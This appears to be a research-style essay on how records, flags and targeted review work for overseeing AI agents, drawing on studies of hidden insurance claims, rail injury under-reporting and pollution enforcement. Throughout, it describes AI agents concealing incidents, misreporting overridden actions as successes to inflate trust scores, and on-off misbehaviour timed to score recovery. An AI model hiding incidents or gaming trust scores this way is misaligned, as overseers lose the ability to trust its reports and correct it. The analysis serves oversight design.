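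Firms that can erase bad results still have an incentive to supply high quality, because a long enough good record earns customers' full trust. But erasing makes that trust slow to build. A self-interested firm can keep its current position cheaply by erasing a bad result, so it will supply high quality only if each further good result raises its future profits fast enough. That limits how long it can take to reach full trust. Customers, however, can recognise honest firms only by the length of their records. If honest firms last a long time, a short record looks suspicious and trust has to grow slowly. When firms last long enough, these two requirements conflict, and a self-interested firm earns an average payoff close to what it would get if nobody trusted it.

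Shortening the records helps only if honest firms are common. If customers need to be 80% sure of high quality before they trust a firm, and 70% of firms are honest, a long-lived self-interested firm earns close to nothing, no matter how much the honest firms disclose of their records. Pei cites a finding that 99.3% of reviews on eBay are positive although many buyers are dissatisfied, which suggests that sellers remove bad reviews.

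For AI oversight, this means a clean record may be weak evidence even when flags still motivate agents. Unlike Pei's customers, an overseer usually knows how many tasks an agent has done, but this helps only if hiding an incident leaves a gap in the record. Under a rule that records only flags, a hidden incident looks like a clean action and may even speed up the agent's recovery. In ACGP, for example, a human override lowers an agent's trust score by 0.08, while a success raises it by 0.02. An agent that passes off an action a person would have overridden as a success therefore ends up with a score 0.10 higher than if the action had been overridden.

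The overseer can make missing reports visible by requiring a short statement of the outcome of every task. If an agent has done 400 tasks and filed 380 statements, the overseer can look into the other 20. An agent that wants to hide an incident then has to write something false, which gives the overseer a specific claim to check and raises *K* if the agent's training has made it reluctant to lie.

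## Evidence that drivers and workplaces hide minor incidents

Insurers see only the accidents that drivers claim for, so if claims fall after an insurer raises the penalty for claiming, drivers may be having fewer accidents or reporting fewer of them. Economists use the term moral hazard for the way insurance changes behaviour. It is ex ante when drivers change their risk of an accident, through how carefully or how much they drive, and ex post when they change which accidents they claim for and which they conceal.

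Accidents in Ontario appeared to decline during a period of major legislative change. *Moral hazard, insurance claims, and repeated insurance contracts* (Robinson and Zheng, 2010) uses insurance data from Ontario and Alberta and attributes much of the decline to a stronger incentive to hide accidents. But provincial totals can't show which drivers changed their behaviour.

Comparing drivers who pay different premiums doesn't solve the problem either. At one Dutch insurer, 21% of drivers in the most expensive class made a claim within a year, compared with 5% in the cheapest. This gap is weak evidence about incentives, because riskier drivers end up in the expensive classes anyway.

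### Dutch drivers after a first claim

Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil (2008), in *Better Safe than Sorry?*, avoided this problem by studying how the same driver's behaviour changes after a claim. They had data from that insurer on 123,169 contracts between 1996 and 2000, with 23,396 claims for accidents that were the driver's fault. The insurer used 20 classes. New drivers start in class 2 and pay the base premium, class 1 pays 120% of it, and classes 14 to 20 all pay 25%. A year without a claim moves a driver up one class, and each claim moves the driver down several:

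| Class now | Next year's premium after no claim | After one claim | After two claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 14 | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 8 | 45% | 80% | 120% |
| 5 | 60% | 120% | 120% |

A driver in class 5 who has already claimed this year loses nothing by claiming again. For a driver in class 20, a first claim leaves next year's premium unchanged, but a second doubles it. Abbring and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the cost of a claim over all later years. A second claim costs less than the first in the low classes and more in the highest.

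This reversal makes the test fairly convincing. If drivers are responding to premiums, a first claim should make a second one more likely in the low classes and less likely in the high ones. If drivers are only more cautious because the accident frightened them or taught them something, later claims should fall in every class.

The main test models each driver's claim rate as

λe^(−β*C*),

where λ is the driver's underlying rate and *C* is the expected future cost of one more claim, in multiples of the base premium. If penalties don't affect behaviour, β is zero. Abbring and colleagues estimate it at between 0.38 and 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.04. At a value of 0.4, each additional base premium that a claim costs lowers the claim rate by a third. The size is approximate, because the formula matches their economic model only when drivers respond weakly. It also combines care and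 hiding.

Simpler tests gave weaker results because few drivers claim twice in a year. Among drivers with exactly two claims, the time before the first claim was longer than the time between the claims for 66% of those in classes 1 and 2 and 41% of those in class 20. If penalties had no effect, both figures should be about 50%. Both differ from 50% in the expected direction, but neither difference is statistically significant.

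To separate hiding from care, Abbring and colleagues assumed that care affects how often accidents happen but not how much damage they do. Any change in the size of a driver's claims must then come from a change in what the driver reports. In the upper ten classes, 127 drivers made at least two claims in a year, and their second claims tended to be larger than their first (*p* = 0.02), as expected if the first claim raised their reporting threshold. In the lower ten classes, the first claim should have been larger, but there was no significant difference. The assumption may also be wrong, because drivers who became more careful might mainly avoid small bumps, which would make their remaining claims larger on average even if they hid nothing.

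Withdrawn claims are more direct evidence. The contract required drivers to report every insured loss as soon as possible, but let them withdraw a claim within six months and keep their bonus. They withdrew 2,463 of 34,491 at-fault claims, or 7%. The share was highest in the middle bonus classes, where a first claim costs the most, and low at both ends. It should be roughly the same in every class if drivers weren't protecting their bonus. These drivers hadn't concealed the accident, since they had told the insurer about it, but they chose to pay for the damage themselves. Drivers who made the same choice before contacting the insurer don't appear in the data.

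### How much drivers hide

A reform in China let researchers measure careful driving separately from the hiding of incidents. From 2015, the insurance regulator increased the effect of past claims on premiums, starting in some regions before others. For example, the surcharge for a driver with one claim in the previous year, compared with a driver with none, rose from 10% to 15%. *Experience Rating and Moral Hazard in Insurance Markets* (Li and Zheng, 2024) compared regions before and after the change, using more than 7 million policies over four years.

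Liability claims pay for damage to other people, who usually want compensation, so drivers have little choice about reporting. Collision claims pay for damage to a driver's own car in an accident that was their fault, and drivers can easily choose not to file them. Monthly liability claims fell by 28% and collision claims by 52%.

If care reduced both kinds of accident by the same proportion, it accounts for 28 of the 52 points, and hiding accounts for the other 24, or about 46% of the fall. On that assumption, drivers still had 72% as many collisions of the kind they used to claim for, but claimed for only two thirds of them. Small claims fell the most. Large collision claims fell less, by an amount consistent with the fall in liability claims, so drivers probably hid few serious accidents. The main weakness of this estimate is that drivers can also settle privately with the other party,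 so some of the 28 points may be hiding too.

Li and Zheng measure how much the reform changed behaviour, which is different from the total number of accidents that drivers hide. Walhin and Paris (2000), in *The True Claim Amount and Frequency Distributions within a Bonus-Malus System*, estimate that total by working backwards from reported claims. They assume that some drivers report everything, while the rest follow the thresholds given by Lemaire's algorithm. They start with a guess at the average threshold and then repeat two steps:

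1. Find the average cost of an accident and the share of honest drivers that best explain the sizes of the reported claims.
2. Find the true accident rates that would produce the reported claim rates, and recalculate the average threshold.

The estimates settle after four rounds at an average threshold of 48 and an average accident cost of 85. Under the assumed exponential distribution, 42.8% of accidents would cost less than 48, but only 13 of the 74 reported claims, or 17.6%, do. Dividing 17.6 by 42.8 gives an estimated 41% of drivers who report every accident, leaving 59% who hide their small ones.

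| Type of driver | Share of drivers | Reported accidents per year | Estimated true accidents per year | True rate above reported rate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 56% | 0.055 | 0.064 | 17% |
| Medium risk | 41% | 0.246 | 0.362 | 47% |
| High risk | 2% | 0.956 | 1.111 | 16% |

High-risk drivers hide relatively little because they are often already in the most expensive class, where another claim can't raise the premium. Low-risk drivers are mostly in the cheapest class, where the reporting threshold is low. Overall, drivers hide about 27% of their accidents. These accidents are small, so the insurer's average cost per policy would be only about 3% higher if drivers reported every accident.

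The method is more useful than the figures. Walhin and Paris made up the 74 claim amounts to illustrate the calculation, although the number of claims per driver comes from an insurance portfolio of about 120,000 people. The result also depends heavily on the exponential distribution. If small accidents are rarer than it implies, many of the accidents counted as unreported never happened.

### Drivers under direct observation

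An insurer can also monitor how people drive instead of waiting for them to report accidents. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a US insurer that offered new customers a device to plug into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking. Drivers got a small discount for taking part, and the recordings affected their later premiums.

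Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' liability claims during and after monitoring, using unmonitored drivers to control for other changes over time. Claims were 23% lower during monitoring. The device was active for only part of the six months, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring for the full period would have made these drivers about 30% safer.

The outcome is still a count of claims, but hiding is unlikely to explain the fall. Liability accidents involve someone else, which is partly why Jin and Vasserman chose them. The insurer also didn't use the monitoring data when it handled claims, so the device gave drivers no obvious new reason to hide an accident. But the improvement ended when the monitoring ended. An overseer who puts a flagged agent under close review for four weeks may likewise get extra care only during those weeks.

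These drivers had volunteered, and people who refused the device may be less able to change how they drive. Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver disliked being monitored as much as paying $93. The device also beeped when it detected bad driving, and the study can't separate the effect of the beeps, or of being watched, from the effect of the financial reward.

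Monitoring also identified risky drivers well. In the following six months, the fifth of drivers with the best scores had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the fifth with the worst scores had 40% more. Taking a driver's claims into account hardly changed the score's predictive power, because claims are too rare to reveal much about one driver in a short time. Flags may also reveal little about an agent that has few incidents.

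### Unreported injuries on Britain's railways

British employers must report certain workplace injuries under regulations called RIDDOR. In 2010 these included major injuries, such as most broken bones, and lost-time injuries, which kept someone from their normal work for more than three days. In April that year the rail regulator noticed that Network Rail, which runs the country's tracks, was reporting about one lost-time injury for every major one, when the regulator would have expected at least two. Network Rail's chairman asked the industry's safety body, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, to investigate.

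RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) combined injury records with interviews and a confidential phone line. It estimates that Network Rail's maintenance and infrastructure projects divisions, including their contractors, failed to report 500 to 600 lost-time injuries over five years, or 37% to 42% of the total. For the whole company, it estimates that 27% to 34% went unreported.

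These estimates assume that the true ratio was between 2.7 and 3 lost-time injuries for every major one. The ratio reported by Network Rail's maintenance division fell from 3.3 in 2005/06 to 1.5 in 2009/10. The reported ratio in construction was only about 2. Using it would imply far fewer missing injuries, but construction injuries are probably underreported too.

Better evidence comes from Network Rail, which reminded staff and contractors of the reporting rules in 2010. Over six reporting periods after the reminder, they recorded 801 minor injuries, compared with 835 in the same periods a year earlier. But the number they classed as reportable lost-time injuries rose from 32 to 82. Since the total barely changed, the most likely explanation is that people had previously been recording many reportable injuries as too minor to report.

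Some of the under-reporting came from confusion, for instance about injured staff who came back on light duties, but RSSB concluded that most was deliberate. Some workers chose not to report, some managers offered incentives to stay quiet, and some contractors had unwritten policies against reporting. That conclusion rests on interviews that were not meant to be a representative sample, so it is less certain than the evidence that injuries went unreported.

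Contractors and their workers had several incentives not to report injuries. Network Rail considered contractors' accident rates when it awarded work, and it had suspended at least one large contractor, Carillion, from bidding for poor safety performance. SHP Online reports a strong belief among contractors that they would lose work if they reported a lost-time injury. The Construction Index adds that workers worried about job security and lost overtime. RSSB found no direct link between accident rates and Network Rail's staff bonuses, and did not think the indirect link through performance assessments had mattered much.

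Network Rail's maintenance teams also competed in a safety league table, which began in October 2007. A team lost 50 points for a lost-time injury but could earn them back with a good report on the accident. It could lose more by missing a certificate for a long period without a reportable injury. Under the 2009/10 rules, an average team of 430 people missed out on 4,300 points if an injury stopped it from reaching 365 days. Like other rules that restart a clean period after an incident, this one penalized late injuries most. RSSB didn't test whether teams hid more injuries as they neared a certificate, but underreporting in maintenance became common only from 2008/09, after the league table started.

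The points affected a team's rank less than staff thought. When Network Rail recalculated the 2009/10 table without injuries and certificates, no team moved more than nine places out of 40. Managers' visits to work sites counted for much more, though staff believed that reported accidents had the biggest effect. An overseer may therefore cause hiding even with a mild rule, if people believe it is harsher than it is.

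Network Rail's directors took the falling accident rate as proof that their safety measures were working. This was plausible, since they had introduced better equipment and new working practices, but the rate could also have fallen because people were hiding accidents. The company has since removed injuries and certificates from the league table.

Severe injuries appear to have gone unreported less often, though the comparison is rough. A check of Network Rail's records found that 14% of major injuries were missing from its internal safety reports, about half the estimated share of missing lost-time injuries. But the same check found only 7% of lost-time injuries missing. It could detect only injuries that had left enough of a trace, whereas the higher estimate comes from the ratio. The difference in cause is clearer. Network Rail attributed most of the missing major injuries to misclassification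 of less obvious cases, such as dislocated joints.

Records can be missing even when no one hid anything. In an earlier study of eight contractors, only a third of the 3,316 incidents in the contractors' own databases also appeared in the industry's database, and most of the others should have been there. In a later audit published by ORR, the rail regulator, two contractors were found to have reported more accidents than ORR's records showed. An overseer should rule out record-keeping failures like these before concluding that an agent has concealed an incident.

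### What carries over to AI agents

The people and firms in these studies had money or work at stake, so the percentages can't be used to predict how often an AI agent would hide an incident. They are more relevant to the companies that operate agents. An operator whose customers compare incident rates is in a similar position to a rail contractor bidding for work, and could hide incidents in the same way, by recording them but classing them as too minor to report. The pressure to hide incidents would be stronger if an overseer gave the operator one score for all its agents, because a report about one agent would then bring closer review of them all.

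People mostly hide minor incidents, but agents may also hide serious ones, because they lack the insurance payment that gives drivers a reason to report serious damage. On the railways, major injuries were probably harder to hide than minor ones, because a broken leg usually involves a hospital and several witnesses. Severe incidents involving agents are similarly hard to hide only if they are conspicuous. If an agent deletes an archive that nobody will open for a year, the loss may be serious and still easy to hide.

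## Inspecting past violators more often

Closer checks on past offenders give them a reason to hide incidents, but they can also produce good behaviour that an overseer wouldn't otherwise have the resources to secure. The best-known argument for this comes from pollution control. In the 1980s American regulators fined few of the violators they caught, yet most factories seemed to comply most of the time. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, gives Connecticut as a typical case. The state knew of about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221.

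In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation based on targeted enforcement, which means inspecting past violators more often than others. A regulator that can't raise its fines can still make violations costly this way.

### Harrington's two groups

The regulator puts every firm in a good group or a bad group. In each period:

1. The firm either pays the cost of complying or violates.
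2. The regulator inspects some firms at random, more of them in the bad group, and fines any violators it finds. Fines are also higher in the bad group.
3. A firm caught violating in the good group moves to the bad group.
4. A firm that passes an inspection in the bad group has a fixed chance of moving back.

All other firms stay in their current group. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, present the model with numbers that make a convenient example. In the good group, the chance of inspection is 20% and the fine is 50, so a violation costs 10 on average. In the bad group, the chance is 50% and the fine is 300, so a violation costs 150 on average. Suppose compliance costs 200, the discount factor is 0.9 per period, and a firm that passes an inspection in the bad group has a 90% chance of leaving it. A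 firm that complies in the bad group then leaves with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 per period.

A firm that looked only at the current period would violate in both groups, because 200 is more than 150. Now let *G* and *B* be the total discounted costs, starting in the good and the bad group, of a firm that violates in the good group and complies in the bad one. Then

*G* = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8*G* + 0.2*B*)

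*B* = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45*G* + 0.55*B*),

which gives *G* = 599 and *B* = 877. The alternatives are worse:

| Firm's policy | Total cost from the good group | Total cost from the bad group |
|---|---|---|
| Violate in the good group, comply in the bad | 599 | 877 |
| Always violate | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In the bad group, complying costs the firm 50 more than the expected fine, but it also gives the firm a 45% chance of moving next period to a position that is 277 cheaper. That chance is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 277, or about 112. Economists call this extra incentive leverage.

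Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, gives a formula for the highest compliance cost that a firm in the bad group will pay. In our example, that limit is 352.5, more than twice the expected fine. If the chance of leaving the group after passing an inspection is 10% instead of 90%, the limit falls to 172.5 and our firm stops complying. An overseer who makes it nearly impossible for a flagged AI agent to return to light review would remove the same incentive to comply.

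The firm still violates whenever it is in the good group. It complies only in the bad group, where it spends 31% of its time. This is more compliance than the regulator could get by treating all firms alike. Across the two groups, the regulator inspects an average of 29% of such firms per period. If it inspected all firms at that rate with the top fine of 300, the expected fine for a violation would be 88 and the firm would never comply.

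Only firms with compliance costs between 10 and 352.5 behave this way. Firms with lower costs always comply, and firms with higher costs never do. Within the range, a worse record predicts better conduct, because every violation comes from a firm in good standing. This problem does not arise in the ordering results for car insurance, which assume that a driver has the same chance of a claim in every class.

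Targeting also doesn't help a regulator who wants full compliance. As Friesen points out, a firm that always complies loses nothing by being in the bad group, so the threat of going there can't make it comply in the good one. An AI agent's position is a little different, because close review delays its work even when it does everything right. If compliance cost 100 in the example, a delay costing about 250 per period in the bad group would make the firm comply in both groups. So review can deter violations by agents with clean records, but in this example the delay has to cost much more than compliance.

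### On-off behaviour

Designers of computer trust systems call the same pattern an on-off attack: a participant misbehaves, acts well until its score recovers, and then misbehaves again. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (Kang and Wu, 2014) studies networks in which users pass pieces of video to each other and some send corrupted ones. If trust is the share of clean pieces, a user who sends one bad piece after every two good ones keeps a score of about two thirds, and can continue indefinitely if the cut-off is 0.5.

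The usual remedy is trust that falls faster than it rises. Kang and Wu's score is

e^(−ρ*P*) × *C* / (*C* + η),

where *C* and *P* count the clean and polluted pieces, and ρ and η are positive constants. They prove that it resists on-off attacks if ρ is greater than ln(1 + 1/η). With η = 10 and ρ = 0.1, which meets the condition, the user who corrupts every third piece never gets above 0.34. Both counts also fade over time, the bad one more slowly, so that the system remembers bad conduct for longer.

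This is hard on honest participants. With the same constants and before any fading, someone who makes one innocent mistake per 100 pieces falls below 0.5 at the seventh mistake.

ACGP's trust score for AI agents shows the trade-off more simply. An agent loses 0.10 for a blocked action and gains 0.02 for a successful one, so its score rises on average if the overseer blocks fewer than one action in six. An agent that misbehaves and gets caught on one action in ten therefore keeps a high score. If the overseer raises the loss to 1.00, the break-even point drops to one action in 51, or about 2%, and this agent's score falls. But so does the score of a blameless agent whose monitor wrongly blocks 2.5% of its actions. An overseer can't push the break-even point below the rate of false flags without lowering the scores of blameless agents too.

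Giving more weight to recent conduct has a similar drawback. Ziauddin, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* that this weighting can make a good service provider look malicious after a few technical faults and let a malicious one regain trust after a few good transactions. Their own trust score dampens sudden changes, and they report that it detects on-off attackers about 44% more accurately than existing methods.

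A harsher remedy is to add a third group for habitual offenders, whom the regulator inspects forever. Cason and Gangadharan describe a model by Greenberg in which this cuts violations dramatically if inspectors never make mistakes. If they sometimes do, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. Suppose 1% of inspections wrongly find a violation, the other numbers are as in the example, and a violation found in the bad group sends the firm to the third. A blameless firm would reach the third group after about 45,000 periods. That hardly matters if a period is three months, but if each action counts as a period, an AI agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would reach it in about 23 days.

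Checking old work may be a better remedy for AI agents. In an experiment that Cason and Gangadharan summarise, Alm and colleagues (1993) compared two tax rules. Under one, getting caught led to guaranteed audits in the following years, and people cheated until an audit and then reported honestly for the next two periods. Under the other, getting caught led to audits of previous years, which later honesty couldn't prevent, and compliance was higher. A regulator usually can't measure last year's emissions, but an overseer with complete logs can check an agent's past actions. However, as described earlier, this gives an agent that has already hidden something more reason to avoid any flag.

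### Moving firms into the bad group at random

Friesen keeps Harrington's rule for leaving the bad group but changes the rule for entering it. The regulator moves firms into the bad group at random, regardless of their record, and lets them out as soon as they pass an inspection. It never inspects the good group. This works because a firm's incentive to comply in the bad group depends on how long it expects to stay in the good group after leaving, not on why it returns.

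The saving can be large. For the firm in the example, with fines of up to 300 and the same 31% compliance, the required inspections are:

| Rule | Inspected in good group | Inspected in bad group | Average inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington's rule, example settings | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| No records: a new random 31% of firms in the bad group each period | 0% | 67% | 21% |
| Harrington's rule, cheapest settings | 5% | 39% | 16% |
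| Friesen's rule, cheapest settings | 0% | 30% | 9% |

A history-dependent rule with badly chosen settings can therefore be more expensive than a rule with no memory. Friesen's rule also can't reach high compliance rates. The ceiling for this firm is about 68%, because a firm that passes an inspection has to spend some time in the good group. Harrington's rule can achieve higher compliance.

If AI agents were moved into close review at random, an agent under light review would have one less reason to hide an incident, because a flag would no longer lead to close review. It would also lose its reason to take care. An overseer who never looked at agents under light review could not find out how they behave.

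Both rules assume that the regulator knows what compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's result may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggest another explanation for the puzzle that Harrington set out to solve, which is that regulators overlook violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another. Coria and Zhang (2015), in *The Harrington Paradox Squared*, extend the targeting so that a firm's group depends on both its record and whether it has adopted cleaner technology.

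### A laboratory test

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model on 114 students at Purdue University, who played for money. Each student chose whether to comply or violate 61 times, over seven sequences of periods. After every period, the sequence had a 90% chance of continuing, which gives the future the same weight as in the example. The inspection rates and fines also matched the example, but the cost of compliance and the chance of leaving the bad group varied.

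The model predicts that a student in the bad group will always comply when the cost is below Friesen's limit and never when it is above. The students were less consistent:

| Cost of compliance | Complied, 10% chance of leaving | Model | Complied, 90% chance of leaving | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 200 | 51% | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 375 | 19% | 0% | 36% | 0% |

Giving students a better chance of leaving after they passed an inspection raised compliance at all three costs, and each increase was statistically significant. But at a cost of 200, where the model predicts a jump from 0% to 100%, compliance rose by only 12 percentage points. In the last three sequences, when the students had more experience, the increase was 18 points.

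The catch appeared too, as participants in the good group chose to comply only 11% of the time when the cost was 200 and the chance of leaving was 90%. An earlier experiment by Clark, Friesen and Muller, which used neutral labels in place of "comply" and "violate", found 12% compliance in the good group and 75% in the bad group.

Cason and Gangadharan explain the gradual response with a model in which people make mistakes, but make fewer of them when mistakes reduce their payoff more. The model fits well. In the settings with the fewest inspections in the previous table, the firm is almost indifferent between complying and violating, so a firm that makes such mistakes would comply in the bad group only about half the time. An overseer should therefore leave enough margin to make complying clearly better for the firm than violating.

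People may also comply for reasons unrelated to their record. In *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance*, Baris, Gupta and Araral ran an inspection game with 164 people in India, Singapore and Kazakhstan, and found far more compliance than the standard theory predicts, even in a static version of the game. High compliance under low fines is therefore not enough to show that leverage is the cause.

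### Air pollution in the United States

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) has the best estimates from real enforcement. It studies 107,705 industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 2007 and 2013. Each plant is classed as in compliance, a regular violator or a high priority violator, and inspections, violations and fines all rise at each step. Average fines are about 13 times higher for high priority violators than for regular ones.

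One Texas oil refinery became a high priority violator in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak. When it had another minor release in 2012, the regulator doubled the fine because of the refinery's status. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after it made two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

The study also uses a measure very close to a penalty score. Within each violator status, it adds up a plant's past violations and reduces their weight by 10% a quarter, a half-life of about 20 months. A higher total predicts more inspections, more violations and a greater chance of a fine. The total resets to zero when the plant returns to compliance.

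Blundell and colleagues estimate the plants' costs in three steps. They first estimate from the data how likely inspections, violations, fines and changes of status are for a plant in any given position. Then they set up a large grid of imaginary plants, each with different costs for inspections, violations, fines, high priority status and investment, and work out when each would invest. Last, they find the mixture of imaginary plants that best reproduces the real pattern of statuses and investments.

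Six types account for nearly 98% of plants. For the most common type, an investment is as burdensome as a $450,000 fine, an inspection as a $37,400 fine, and a quarter in high priority status as a $5,600 fine. The second most common type seems to benefit from inspections, so closer scrutiny doesn't penalize every plant.

The estimates allow a simulation without escalation, in which regular and high priority violators pay the same fines and high priority status has no cost of its own:

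| Per plant and quarter | Current rules | Equal fines, same total | Equal fines, same pollution damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being a high priority violator | 1.4% | 30.8% | 2.8% |
| Chance of an inspection | 9.4% | 20.5% | 9.9% |
| Average fine | $320 | $320 | $1,980 |
| Pollution damage | $1.53 million | $4.04 million | $1.53 million |

Without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total in fines, or fines would have to be 519% higher to prevent the increase. The first figure is so large partly because the same total would be spread over a third of all plants instead of a twentieth, so each violator faces smaller fines. Both figures are also imprecise, and the 90% confidence interval for the average fine in the last column runs from $1,465 to $6,750. Making the current rules steeper would achieve little, since doubling the fines for high priority violators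 reduces damage by only 3.3%.

Escalation is more valuable here because plants differ. Plants that can fix a problem cheaply do so while fines are low, and only those that still haven't fixed it go on to face high fines. This partly answers Raymond's objection, although the study doesn't test Harrington's rule.

The main limitation for AI oversight is that the simulations change the fines but keep the inspection policy for each status fixed, so they show the value of escalating penalties but provide little evidence about more frequent inspection. The company with the four-week rule has no fines, only review. Evidence on inspections alone is weaker. Cason and Gangadharan cite Eckert's study of petroleum storage sites in Canada, which found that inspections deterred later violations only slightly. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell, 2020) examines an unexpected change in how Florida's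 regulators used their enforcement powers and finds that all the state's plants cut emissions and complied better.

Shimshack and Ward (2018) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about where to aim penalties. Using data on water pollution, they estimate that an extra sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators. This is because regulators seldom have to follow through on threats against these firms, not because the firms respond more strongly. Suppose a tougher penalty prevents one violation per 100 opportunities in each of two groups, leaving one violation in the first group and 20 in the second. The regulator then imposes one penalty per violation prevented in the first group and 20 in the second. If close review takes a lot of resources, an overseer might likewise do better to promise a serious review after a first flag than to keep adding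 weeks of review for agents with many flags.

### Whether inspectors find every violation

Harrington's model assumes that an inspection always reveals whether the firm is complying. The laboratory experiment makes the same assumption, and Kang and Wu's users can tell when a piece of video is corrupt. Friesen notes that the results still hold with imperfect inspections, as long as they can distinguish compliant firms from violators to some degree. But that allows for honest mistakes by the inspector, not for attempts by the firm to mislead. In the air-pollution model, plants learn of violations at the same time as the regulator, so they have nothing to hide. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) adds accidental violations that a firm can choose to disclose.

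Suppose a firm in the example can pay to fool inspectors. If this works in the bad group, the firm returns to the good group just as if it had complied, so it will do this whenever the cost is below 200. Suppose instead that inspections are too thorough to fool in the bad group but not in the good group. A firm caught in the good group pays a fine of 50 and moves to the bad group, which costs it 0.9 × 277 in today's money. With a 20% chance of inspection, the firm would pay up to 60 per period to pass for certain, six times the expected fine. The leverage that makes firms comply in the bad group therefore also gives them more reason to hide violations in the good group.

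Undetected violations also cast doubt on the high compliance that prompted Harrington's model. Heyes cites a 1979 report by the US General Accounting Office, which estimated that only 3% of the sites listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually complied. Regulators generally listed a site as compliant unless they had shown otherwise, much as an AI agent's record stays clean until someone flags a violation.

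Heyes (1994) models firms that can make themselves harder to inspect. A factory might set up clean but useless areas for inspectors to sample, or buy the surrounding land so that remote sensors must be further away. In the model, more frequent inspections encourage such spending and can make pollution worse, while more thorough inspections discourage the spending. Heyes concludes that regulators should inspect less often but more thoroughly where firms have a lot of scope to hide. For an AI agent under close review, that could mean checking fewer actions but comparing each one with the logs and the state of the files instead of relying on the agent's account.

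## What an overseer learns from flags and from their absence

If an agent gets flagged, the overseer knows that something happened, or at least that somebody reported it. A record without flags is harder to interpret, because the agent may be safe, nobody may have looked, or the agent may have hidden its incidents.

Suppose one agent in five is risky and has an incident on 5% of its tasks, while the others never have one. There are no false flags, so a single flag proves that an agent is risky. What an overseer can conclude from 100 tasks without a flag depends on the checking:

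| Checking over the 100 tasks | Chance that a risky agent gets no flag | Chance that an unflagged agent is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, nothing hidden | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| Every task, but a risky agent hides nine incidents in ten | 61% | 13% |
| A random 5% of tasks, nothing hidden | 78% | 16% |
| None | 100% | 20% |

The record looks the same in all four cases. An overseer who also notes which tasks somebody checked can tell the last two cases from the first. Concealment is harder to rule out because, as explained earlier, a safe agent and an agent that hides incidents can have the same flag rate.

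### Learning only where the overseer looks

Past violations can help inspectors decide where to look. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) cites New York City's search for homes illegally divided into smaller units. When inspectors followed up the worst-sounding complaints, 13% of inspections led them to conditions bad enough to order people out. After the city started using its data to choose buildings, the figure rose to more than 70%. But inspectors get little new data about the buildings they skip, and a building that was safe last year may not be safe now.

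In Che and colleagues' model of this problem, the environment switches at random between safe and risky, and the overseer can't see which it is. A risky spell might be a period when a new way around a security control is circulating. Agents have opportunities to misbehave only in risky spells. The overseer pays for every check and learns of an incident only if a check catches it.

A detection proves that the environment is risky, so the overseer's estimate *p* of the chance of a risky spell jumps to 1. Between detections, *p* changes at the rate

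*a*(1 − *p*) − *bp* − *myp*(1 − *p*).

Here *a* is the rate at which a safe environment turns risky, *b* is the rate at which a risky one turns safe, *m* is the number of incidents per week in a risky spell, and *y* is the share of work the overseer checks. In words, suspicion rises because a safe spell may have ended, falls because a risky spell may have ended, and falls further because checks have found nothing. If nobody checks, *y* is zero and the last term disappears. The overseer then learns nothing from the absence of flags, and suspicion drifts toward the long-run average, *a*/(*a* + *b*).

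In this example, *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.15 and *m* = 1, so the environment is risky 25% of the time. Checking everything takes 2 hours a week, and a check that catches an incident also stops it. An undetected incident requires 10 hours of repairs.

An overseer who ignores all past data expects 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 hours of damage a week without checks. Checking takes 2 hours a week, which is less than the expected damage, so the overseer checks everything forever.

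A short-sighted overseer uses the data but makes a check only when its immediate benefit justifies it, which is when *p* is above 20%. After a detection this overseer checks everything, and if nothing else turns up, *p* falls to 20% in about 3.2 weeks. Stopping altogether would then let *p* rise back above 20%, and checking everything would push it lower, so the overseer checks the share that holds *p* steady. At 20%, the two switching terms add 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01 a week and clean checks subtract 0.16*y*, so *y*, the share checked, is one sixteenth.

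Using the data this way gains nothing. When *p* is above 20%, the overseer spends 2 hours a week on full checking. At exactly 20%, each hour of checking prevents an hour of damage, so checking and damage also total 2 hours a week. The data could lower that total only if *p* fell below 20%, where it is better to check less. But *p* can fall that far only if the overseer keeps checking after it has stopped lowering the total. Che and colleagues prove in general for their model that this short-sighted use of data does exactly as well in the long run as ignoring it.

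The best policy also checks everything when suspicion is high and holds it steady at a cutoff, but the cutoff is lower. For an overseer who doesn't discount the future, it is about 10% in this example. Holding *p* there takes checks on a third of the work:

| Overseer | Average share of work checked | Undetected incidents per week | Total loss in hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores past data | 100% | 0 | 2.0 |
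| Uses data short-sightedly | 15% | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Follows the best policy | 50% | 0.05 | 1.5 |

The extra checks are useful because the overseer learns from them when it can safely check less. The gain exists only at intermediate levels of risk. If incidents are rare enough, even the best policy eventually stops checking, and if they are common enough, it always checks everything.

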